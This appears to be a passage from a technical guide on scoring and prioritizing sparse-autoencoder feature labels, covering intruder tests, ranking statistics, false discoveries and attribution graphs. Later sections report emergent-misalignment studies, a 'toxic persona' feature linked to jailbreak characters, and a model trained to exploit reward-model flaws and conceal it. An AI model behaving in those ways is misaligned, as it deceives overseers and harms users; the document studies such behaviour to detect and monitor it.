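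$$\bar{x} = \sum_b W_b \bar{x}_b, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{W_b^2 s_b^2}{n_b}}$$

If the bands hold 10%, 60% and 30% of the eligible features and the researcher draws 200 from each, the interval for the rarest band shrinks from ±0.03 to about ±0.017, while the interval for the whole dictionary widens only slightly, from ±0.010 to ±0.012. The whole-dictionary interval could narrow if the bands have very different averages, because the differences between bands would no longer add to the error. To get the most precise overall mean, the researcher would draw from each band in proportion to its size times its spread.

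SAEBench samples features uniformly by default, but stratifying by firing rate seems an obvious option, since researchers already have the firing counts from checking eligibility. Stratifying this way improves the estimate for rare features as a group, but any particular rare feature is still unlikely to be drawn.

Firing-rate bands also help in choosing how to weight features in an average. A uniform average counts a feature that fires on 1% of tokens the same as one that fires on a millionth of them. This is the right average for someone who will browse the dictionary as an index. Someone who looks at the features active on a piece of text will see the common ones far more often, so their average should weight features by firing rate.

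Paulo and colleagues give an idea of what such a user sees. They picked four tokens in one sentence and listed labels for features active on those tokens. One label, about feminine third-person pronouns, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, "Verbs and verb-related phrases indicating necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity", scored 0.63 and 0.59.

### Scoring features without writing labels

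A low average score may mean that the features are incoherent or that the explainer wrote poor labels for good features. Changing the prompt or the explainer changes the score even though the dictionary is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the explainer. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell by intuition where it will fire, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

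Their main test, intruder detection, adapts an older method for judging topic models. A language model reads five passages of 32 tokens and picks the odd one out. The feature fires at similar strengths on four of them, and the tokens it fires on are marked. The feature doesn't fire on the fifth, the intruder, but other features do, and random tokens in it are marked. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The feature's score is the share of intruders the model finds over many rounds, averaged across the range of firing strengths.

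The researchers tested this on 56 features from SAEs for a model of 135 million parameters, and played the game themselves for comparison. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time among the passages where the features fired most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%. By the arithmetic above, a sample of 56 gives only a rough estimate for the dictionaries as a whole, where the share of features above 80% could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%.

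The experiment gives better evidence that a language model can replace the human player. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human scores, close to the 0.87 between two human players on a smaller set. Claude generally scored features lower than people did, which suggests that it wasn't finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. The choice of model matters a lot, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, barely better than guessing, and its scores correlated at only 0.64 with the human ones.

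Intruder scores agree fairly well with fuzzing (0.74) and less well with detection (0.59), perhaps because both intruder detection and fuzzing mark individual tokens. A variant that takes less compute checks whether a small embedding model gives similar embeddings to the passages on which a feature fires. Its scores were mostly near chance and correlated only 0.48 with the human scores.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. In this version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder activates it at a different strength from the others. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest passages 51% of the time, so for many features strong and weak activations look different.

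Intruder detection saves little money, because it skips only the label, which was the cheap part, and needs many rounds per feature. At 50 rounds, the example text alone comes to 8,000 tokens per feature. It also leaves the researcher with no labels to read. But it is probably the better test for comparing how interpretable two dictionaries are, because the result doesn't depend on how well the explainer did.

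### What a high average means

On the SAEBench scale, a score of 0.839 is only about 44% of the way from the floor of 0.71 to a perfect score. If the scorer got all ten random passages right, it recognized fewer than two of the four passages where the feature fires.

The most serious objection is that SAEs with random parts might score as well as trained ones. Chanin cites a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues report that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on automated labeling and on two other kinds of test. If that holds generally, a good average score is no evidence that training found anything real.

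Other experiments found the opposite. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels for an SAE with random weights scored close to chance. Chanin built a random SAE with about as many active features per token as a trained one, and compared 200 features from each. The random SAE scored 0.694 and the trained one 0.790. The random score is slightly below the floor, so the random SAE's labels seem to have carried no useful information.

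A third SAE in the same experiment may help to explain the disagreement. Chanin kept the trained encoder, which decides when each feature fires, and shuffled the decoder so that every feature had some other feature's direction. This SAE can't rebuild the model's activations properly, and it did far worse on the SAEBench measures that involve changing or removing features. On the labeling test it scored 0.790, the same as the original, because the labeling score depends only on when features fire and not on the decoder. A partly random SAE could therefore match a trained one if its features still fire in regular patterns, while a fully random one falls short. A good average score is evidence that the features fire on recognizable kinds of text, but of little beyond that.

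Scoring labels against random passages can make them look more precise than they are, because random passages are easy to rule out. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored labels against random passages and then against harder ones, on which a feature with a similar direction fires but the labeled feature doesn't. The score is the chance that the scorer ranks a passage on which the labeled feature fires above one on which it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. For random features from eight models, with labels written by Qwen2.5 32B, scores ran from 0.72 to 0.83 against random passages and from 0.64 to 0.71 against the harder ones. Many labels describe roughly what a feature responds to but don't distinguish it from similar features.

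The average score can also rise while a dictionary gets worse in another way. Karvonen and colleagues found that labeling scores generally rose as they widened their dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 features. But a fault called absorption also became more common in every architecture they tried, though only slightly in one. Absorption happens when one concept implies another. For example, an SAE may learn one feature for India and another for Asia that doesn't fire when India comes up, because training favors firing fewer features. The label "Asia" would still score well, since few random passages mention India.

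An average over random features may not hold for the features a researcher cares about. Delisle and Tan compared 100 random features per model with the 100 whose removal most worsened the model's predictions. They had Qwen write the labels and Mistral Small 24B score them, then swapped the roles.

| Model | Most damaging, Qwen labels | Random, Qwen labels | Most damaging, Mistral labels | Random, Mistral labels |
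|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.566 | 0.723 | 0.626 | 0.704 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.734 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.568 | 0.812 | 0.645 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.728 | 0.777 |

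In the first five models, the most damaging features had much worse labels than randomly chosen features, and with Qwen as explainer some of the scores were close to what guessing would give. In the last three models the gaps were small, and with 100 features in each group, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, a few extremely large values that put most of the variation in a model's activations along a single direction. SAEs rebuild that direction from a more or less arbitrary set of features. Removing any of these features does a lot of damage, but they have no clear meaning to label. When the researchers took the direction out before training, the damaging features in the five affected models scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with Qwen's labels, much closer to the random features' scores, though a gap of about 0.10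 remained for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers trained these small SAEs themselves, and the gap may be smaller or absent in other dictionaries. But somebody who picks features by their effect on the model can't assume that the dictionary's average score applies to the labels of those features. They should score those labels separately, which takes little compute for a short list.

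## Finding the features tied to a behavior and labeling only those

Prioritized labeling starts by finding the features that matter for a behavior, such as a model's refusals. Researchers usually compare how the dictionary's features activate on texts that show the behavior and on texts that don't. Labeling a few hundred features takes little work, so most of the effort goes into choosing them and checking that they are related to the behavior.

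### The procedure

Published versions differ in the details, but most are variations on five steps:

1. Collect one set of texts that show the behavior and another set that don't, and put some of each aside.
2. Run the rest through the model and the dictionary, and record how strongly each feature fires on each text.
3. Rank the features by a measure of how closely they relate to the behavior.
4. Label the top *k*.
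5. Check that these features still separate the two sets on the texts put aside, then change their strength inside the model and see whether the behavior changes.

The two sets of texts should match in everything except the behavior. If all the deceptive texts are about money and all the honest ones are about cooking, features for banks and invoices will rank highest. Step 2 also involves choosing how to combine a feature's strengths on each token into one number per text. Averaging over the tokens favors features that fire steadily, while taking the maximum also picks up features that fire only once.

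The intervention in step 5 is usually steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. If steering toward a feature produces the behavior and steering away from it removes the behavior, the feature probably helps cause it.

### Ranking measures

The simplest measure is the difference in mean activation between the two sets, after putting all features on the same scale:

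$$z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 0]$$

Here *f_i* is the strength of feature *i* on a text, *μ_i* and *σ_i* are its mean and standard deviation over all the texts, and *y* is 1 if the text shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by *σ_i* keeps features that fire strongly everywhere from filling the top of the ranking. It also makes ranking by the size of Δ the same as ranking by correlation, since the correlation between feature and behavior is Δ√(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the share of texts that show the behavior.

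This measure puts rare features at a disadvantage. Suppose one feature fires on 2% of the texts with the behavior and on none of the others, while a second fires on 60% of the texts with the behavior and 40% of the rest. If the two sets are the same size and each feature is either on or off, Δ is 0.2 for the first feature and 0.4 for the second. A short list could therefore leave out the first feature, even though it fires only on texts with the behavior.

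A sparse probe considers the features together. It is a small classifier that predicts the behavior from all the candidate features at once, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero:

$$P(y = 1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}, \qquad \min_{w,\,b}\; -\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid z_j) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The features are then ranked by the size of their weights, |*w_i*|. If two features fire on nearly the same texts, the probe tends to keep one and drop the other. This makes the list shorter and less repetitive, but which of the two it keeps can be nearly arbitrary.

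Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used sparse probes to monitor AI agents, which are language models that call outside tools such as databases. The probes used the model's features just before each step to predict whether the step required a tool. A probe on 200 features of GPT-OSS 20B was right on 75% of held-out steps, and a probe on 2,000 features of Gemma 3 27B was right on 71%. About half the steps required a tool. Probes on the raw activations did better on held-out data, so the reason to use features is that people can inspect them.

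That argument depends on the labels being informative. Tatsat and Shater labeled only a few of the selected features, and an auditor would learn very little from some of the top labels for GPT-OSS, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". The labels were more informative for a second probe, which predicted how risky the next tool call was, since all five of the features they list for Gemma concern passwords or logins. When they set ten of the top features to zero, 4 of the probe's 10 test decisions for GPT-OSS changed, but nobody has yet shown that the features affect whether the model itself calls a tool.

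When the behavior appeared after further training, researchers can compare two versions of the model. They run the same prompts through both, use the same dictionary for both, and rank features by the change in average strength:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

Both versions of the model get the same prompts, so differences in topic matter less than they do between two sets of texts. However, the comparison assumes that one dictionary suits both versions. That is reasonable after a short round of fine-tuning, but longer training could create features that the old dictionary doesn't contain, and the comparison would miss them.

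The last measure, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Let *m* be a number that describes the output, such as how much the model favors the first word of a refusal over the first word of a helpful answer. Removing feature *i* subtracts *f_i d_i* from the activations *x*, where *d_i* is the feature's direction. For a small change, the effect on *m* is approximately

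$$m(x) - m(x - f_i d_i) \approx f_i \,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$$

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution score. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to compute the gradient and every feature's score, whereas removing a million features one at a time would take a million runs. The approximation gets worse when a feature is strong or when later layers respond to its removal in complicated ways. *m* should be specific to the behavior, because Delisle and Tan found that the features whose removal did the most damage to a model's general predictions often had poor labels. An attribution graph extends the calculation to the influence of features on each other.

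### A worked case: civility at council meetings

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) combined the first two measures in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. One of their datasets contains public comments from city council meetings in California, each marked as civil or uncivil. They wanted to know which aspects of a comment are associated with civility, and they looked for them in dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

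They first dropped features that were unlikely to be useful, including those that never varied, those that fired in more than 70% of the corpus, and those whose existing labels contained words such as "punctuation", "code" or "math". The last filter works only if the dictionary is already labeled. A team with a new dictionary would have to skip it and discard such features after labeling the top of the list, which adds little work.

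Next they calculated the normalized difference for each remaining feature and kept the top *k*, with *k* set to 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. They trained an L1-regularized logistic regression (the sparse probe above) on the selected features and chose the penalty by cross-validation. The weights from such a probe are biased and depend on how many features it includes, so they ranked features by persistence, the median position of each feature across the fits. A feature that ranked third with 16 candidates and ninetieth with 256 would rank below one that stayed near tenth throughout.

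They looked at labels, which came from Neuronpedia, only after this step, and picked by hand three features per layer that were both persistent and clearly related to the topic. Without an existing index, they would have needed labels for at most 256 features per dictionary.

To test steering, they had the models reply to 300 texts from each dataset at 25 steering strengths, or 7,500 replies per feature. They checked whether the feature's direction became more prominent in the replies as the strength increased, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each reply's coherence. When they steered a feature labeled as insults, Qwen's reply to a speaker who wanted to ban leaf blowers changed from warm agreement to mockery. Steering other features had little effect at any strength. Features from the middle layers scored highest on a measure combining responsiveness and coherence. In Gemma, the average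 was 4.20 at layer 20, compared with 1.16 at layer 9 and 2.25 at layer 31.

This confirms that some of the selected features change what a model writes. It doesn't show that people would find the resulting text less civil, because Feldman and colleagues simulated the outcomes and left the experiment with human readers to others.

### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

A well-known use of prioritized labeling concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI saw the same effect after training on bad advice. For example, a GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The researchers looked for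 the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million features.

They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behavior through GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their average strength increased. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each, at one fixed strength. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features to interpret. They read the texts on which each feature fired most strongly, had OpenAI's o3 model write explanations, and listed the words that each feature's direction favors.

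The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers then tested the label on new material, using 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. A grader judged which jailbreaks told the model to play an unrestrained character. The feature's peak strength separated these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly (0.96, where 0.5 is guessing) and from other jailbreaks nearly as well (0.93).

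The study numbers each feature by its position in the ranking, so we can see how much the ranking helped. The four features with the strongest effect were numbers 10, 89, 31 and 55. The other six were between 249 and 573, so a cutoff at 200 would have missed them. Two of those six have labels about mixed fiction and first-person narrative. Someone searching a list of labels for signs of misalignment would probably not have picked them, but the study found them because it steered with the features before labeling them.

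Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models but labeled features before choosing candidates. They compared two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on subtly harmful advice and one on sound advice in the same field, so that changes caused by medical or legal material in general would cancel out. They took the 200 features that increased most in each of three fields, found or generated labels for them, and read the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model. Most of the 200 tracked things unrelated to alignment, such as the structure of a conversation or particular tokens.

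| Model | Candidates steered | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

Overall, 25 of 126 candidates worked, or about 20%. The best one, a Gemma 3 feature for harmful jailbreak characters, caused more misalignment than the harmful training, which reached 35% at most. An earlier study that selected features differently had also found three of the four Llama features that worked, which makes a fluke less likely.

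As a baseline for the 20% success rate, the researchers also steered 50 random features per model from the same top 200, for three of the models. The average best misalignment rate was 0.06% for Gemma 2, 0.06% for Llama and 0.20% for Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the features chosen by label, so reading the labels helped a lot. A feature's position within the top 200 did not correlate with its effect when steered, so the ranking seems useful mainly for cutting a dictionary down to a few hundred features.

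The two studies reach opposite conclusions on whether to label or steer first. Labeling 1,000 candidates with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about 56 cents, while steering all of them on 44 prompts would require generating and grading at least 44,000 answers. Labeling first is the sensible default on a small budget. But it can miss features whose labels don't sound relevant, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, so steering the whole shortlist first is probably better if the budget allows.

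A feature with a reliable label can also serve as a monitor. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Their ordinary misalignment test still showed 0% at that point and first detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

### When nobody knows the behavior yet

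Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively easy case. They already knew the behavior, a grader could detect it, and they had prompts that reliably produced it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a harder test in 2025, a model with a hidden objective for auditors to uncover. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the model and uses an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. Training taught the model to exploit a series of invented flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to confess. Since the flaws are made up, an outside reviewer can't tell from the outputs that anything is wrong. In a baseline test that asked the replica to review its own behavior, it never admitted to exploiting them.

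The five-step procedure can't begin here, because nobody knows which texts show the behavior. An auditor may still have an earlier version of the model or some of the training data. Wang and colleagues tried ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100, so someone who read those 100 labels would have come across them. The researchers don't know how well the steering step would work without a test for the behavior. In their experiment, misalignment was also probably one of the largest changes that the training caused, and a subtle objective might be much further down the list.

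### Searching texts for hypotheses

Social scientists use the same procedure to study texts rather than models. Peng and colleagues describe a method by Movva and colleagues that starts from a question such as why some headlines get more clicks. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and labels only those. To label a feature, the explainer compares texts on which it fires strongly with texts on which it doesn't fire, and describes the difference. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines containing a certain concept get more engagement.

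Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested this kind of selection in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ranked 61,521 labeled features of a Llama 3.3 70B dictionary by how much more often each one appeared in one collection of documents than in another. The collections had known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres, and GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched those differences, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for something related. The average score was 0.75 for film descriptions and 0.8 for answers written in different tones.

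They then compared the answers of different AI models to the same prompts. Because existing labels were sometimes bad, they wrote new ones for the top 200 features. A language model turned the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and another model checked each hypothesis against every answer. Grok 4, for instance, clarified ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. Using language models alone cost two to eight times as much as this method, even with the new labels included in its cost.

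The check used the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses, so it would catch a wrong label but not a difference that existed only in that sample. A difference of 20 points over 1,000 prompts is much too large to be luck, though. The researchers also found no labels for about 4,000 of the dictionary's 65,536 features. They suggest that Goodfire, the company that trained the dictionary, had removed many harmful features. If so, no ranking could have brought those features up, whatever the texts contained.

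### False leads

A search through a million features will turn up irrelevant ones that look relevant. At a significance level of *p* = 0.001, an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, so about 1,000 would pass. If 1,200 features pass in total, roughly five out of six are irrelevant. Features that tend to fire together also tend to pass together, so the number of irrelevant features that pass in any one search could be far above or below 1,000.

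Even the features at the top of the list may be unrelated to the behavior. With 400 texts, half of which show the behavior, the best of a million irrelevant, independent features would have a correlation of about 0.24 with it by chance. The measured strength of the top features is therefore too high on average, even for those that are related to the behavior, and a fair estimate requires texts that weren't used to rank them.

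The strictest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false lead at 5%, each of a million features needs a p-value below 0.00000005. In the example with 400 texts, this raises the required correlation from about 0.16 to 0.27. Rare features are especially unlikely to pass. Even one that fires only on texts with the behavior would have to fire on about 26 of them.

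Researchers who can live with a few false leads have gentler options. One is to limit the probability of *k* or more false leads, where *V* is the number of false leads and α is the accepted risk:

$$P(V \ge k) \le \alpha$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false leads among the features that pass. It sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *j* at which the inequality below holds, and keeps every feature up to that position. Here *q* is the share of false leads the researcher will tolerate.

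$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{N}\, q$$

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses the first option, partly because the standard form of the second assumes that the tests are independent or related in a known way. His method, designed for economists with a few hundred survey answers, tests every feature in a dictionary of about 10,000 and uses resampling to account for features that fire together. It labels only the features that pass, then scores the labels on texts the explainer didn't see. The analysis takes about an hour on one rented graphics card. Because the method tests every feature, researchers have little room to pick the ones they hoped to find.

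Testing again on the texts set aside is simpler and nearly as effective. Of the 1,000 features that passed by luck, only about one would pass a second time at the same level. The two sets have to be independent, so passages from one document should all go into the same set. Tests should also count texts rather than tokens, because tokens within a text are closely related and counting them separately makes weak evidence look strong.

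None of this removes features that differ between the two sets for an uninteresting reason. More data makes this worse, because with enough texts even a trivial difference in formatting becomes statistically significant. Matching the sets is the best protection, but where that isn't possible, researchers can record the nuisance factors and include them in the selection step. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does this with Movva and colleagues' method. If topic is one of the recorded factors, for example, a feature has to predict the outcome better than topic alone would.

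Labeling a feature that is unrelated to the behavior costs only a fraction of a cent, but the label can make the feature look relevant. Suppose an explainer sees only passages from a set of deceptive answers. The passages will all involve deception whatever the feature responds to, so a feature for question marks may be labeled "evasive questions". A researcher who hopes to find a deception feature is unlikely to doubt that label. The explainer should therefore also see passages from the same set on which the feature doesn't fire, as in Movva and colleagues' method, and nobody should tell it what the researcher is looking for. Labeling some random features as well also helps. If their labels sound just as relevant, the labels of the selected features are no evidence that those features are tied to the behavior.

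Carlson warns that ready-made labels are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training data, and recommends writing new ones from the texts under study. This should improve accuracy, but it makes the deception problem above more likely. Scoring each label on both the study's texts and general ones would show whether the label merely reflects the topic of the study's texts.

Steering also has a multiple-comparison problem. If someone tries 1,000 features at several strengths and keeps the best results, some of those results will be due to chance. The selected features therefore need another test on new prompts, along with random features given the same treatment. Vetter and colleagues graded 240 answers per test, so one stray answer adds 0.4 percentage points to a feature's rate.

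Steering toward a feature also shows only that it can cause a behavior at an artificial strength, not that the model normally relies on it. Turning the feature down in a model that already misbehaves gives better evidence. Vetter and colleagues cut misalignment to about 1% in all three fields by turning down one Gemma 2 feature. But turning down the features that had caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't restore good behavior across the fields.

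## Labeling the features in an attribution graph

An attribution graph requires only one prompt and the token the model produced next, whereas ranking features over a dataset requires many texts that show a behavior. The graph contains the features that were active on that prompt and influenced that token. There are usually a few dozen to a few hundred of them, so labeling them costs between a few cents and a dollar. Turning the labeled features into an account of what the model did is harder.

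### Building and pruning a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that most later work follows. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each transcoder feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The largest transcoder they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

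For a given prompt, they swap the transcoder in and add back whatever it gets wrong, so that the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original. They also freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and the scaling factors in the normalization layers. With those fixed, features affect each other linearly, and the total input to a feature *t* is a plain sum:

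$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a_s* is the activation of an earlier node *s*, and *w* is the weight of the connection from *s* to *t*. Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activity that the transcoder does not reproduce.

Roughly a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

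$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in *B* for the likely next tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. A similar step removes weak edges. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, so the ranking is a fair guide to which nodes matter.

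Pruning by influence can still drop something important. Suppose the token "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% from a "capital" feature, and "say Austin" gets 70% of its input from a "Texas" feature and 30% from "capital". The influences are 0.6 for "say Austin", 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for "capital" and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for "Texas". If these were the only nodes, the top two would hold about 74% of the total, and an 80% threshold would drop "Texas", the step a researcher would most want to see. Real graphs have hundreds of nodes, so the cutoff falls among much weaker ones, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale.

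The pruning threshold also affects the cost of labeling. Ameisen and colleagues took the graph for one prompt, which has the model finish an acronym, and pruned it at four thresholds. The last column below assumes that labeling costs a tenth of a cent per node, about the price of the cheapest automated pipeline. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph.

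| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 | $0.24 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 | $0.14 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 | $0.06 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 | $0.03 |

The costs are upper limits, since tokens and error nodes need no labels. Moving from the default to 95% quadruples the cost but adds only 18 cents, so making the graph easier to read is a better reason to prune hard than saving money.

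The same threshold can leave very different numbers of features in different dictionaries. With single-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a 70% threshold leaves about 585 features per graph, rather than 27. Part of the difference probably comes from the type of transcoder. When a model keeps amplifying the same information, single-layer transcoders need a new feature for it at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features with single-layer transcoders, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Cross-layer transcoders leave fewer features to label, but they can hide steps that the model takes.

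### Reading a circuit by hand

Even a pruned graph is hard to read feature by feature, so researchers group features that play the same role into supernodes. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each for a different way of writing the word. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three form one supernode. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same features might belong in different groups. Each supernode is therefore a judgment about one prompt, so researchers can't look it up in an index.

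Labeling these features by hand is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two researcher-hours per graph, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) gives about two hours for an experienced person. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method covered the range of groups they needed.

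Reading a circuit takes much less work if the reader has a narrow question. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On balanced data, the classifier was right only about 62% of the time because it had mostly learned gender.

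In SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), the researchers used attribution to find the 67 SAE features, out of hundreds of thousands, that mattered most to the classifier's decisions. A person read the examples for each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy to about 88%, and retraining the classifier afterward raised it to 93%, about as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers did this without any biographies of male nurses. However, annotating a graph requires working out a feature's role in a computation, which is much harder than deciding whether the feature is about gender.

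### Labeling each feature, then grouping the labels

Patel and colleagues automated the annotation in the simplest way they could think of, by giving a language model the labels and asking it to group them. They used GPT-5 mini as the annotator throughout, on graphs for Gemma 2 2B from the open-source library circuit-tracer.

The annotator first labels each feature using five passages from Neuronpedia on which it fires and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The annotator also gets the prompt that produced the graph, but is told to use it only to settle ambiguities. Each label has a name of one to five words and a few words of detail. If a feature consistently makes a particular word more likely, its name starts with "say", which distinguishes "say Texas" from "Texas". For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature, which fires on the word "capital" in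 texts about loans and markets, was labeled "capital (economics)".

Grouping has three phases, and in each one the annotator also sees the prompt and the model's three likeliest next tokens:

1. It reads the labels of the 50 most influential features and proposes named supernodes. It can leave a feature ungrouped if it seems irrelevant.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50 to existing supernodes, or leaves them ungrouped. It seldom creates a new supernode at this point.
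3. It refines the result by merging equivalent supernodes, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions leave features for punctuation and grammar ungrouped, and separate features that suppress a concept from those that represent it. How finely to divide a topic depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, the states around Texas might form one supernode while Texas has its own.

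Labeling a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and labeling one with about 585 features costs about $0.60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per feature. The larger graph takes 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens, or about 370 output tokens per feature. A label has at most 35 words, so most of the output is probably the annotator's reasoning. At the GPT-5.6 Luna prices used earlier, the same tokens would cost about $0.40.

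Patel and colleagues evaluated the supernodes by comparing them with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model gets a description of a supernode and must pick which of ten feature labels belongs to it. In the other, the model must pick which five of ten passages activate the supernode's features.

| Supernodes from | Features grouped | Supernodes | Picking the feature | Picking the passages |
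|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The test with labels is biased toward the pipeline. Its wrong options are features that the annotator, whether a person or the pipeline, left ungrouped. A person who groups 34 features out of several hundred leaves out many that would have fit, so some of the "wrong" options are reasonable answers. The pipeline's ungrouped features are mostly ones it had already judged irrelevant, so they are easy to rule out. The test with passages has the same problem but relies less on the wording of labels, and on that test the person and the pipeline do about equally well.

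In the table, labeling all the features instead of the top 100 costs about six times as much and adds about one supernode, since most of the additional features join existing supernodes. For a first look at a graph, 100 labels are probably enough.

Patel and colleagues then ran the pipeline on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Birmingham. Half involved US states and half other countries. In 97 graphs, the annotator produced a supernode for the right state or country. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature but the annotator didn't group it, and in the last, no such feature remained after pruning. When the researchers set the intermediate supernodes to zero, the correct answer became less likely, and when they doubled them, it became more likely. The annotator therefore wasn't just inventing the step from its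 own knowledge of geography.

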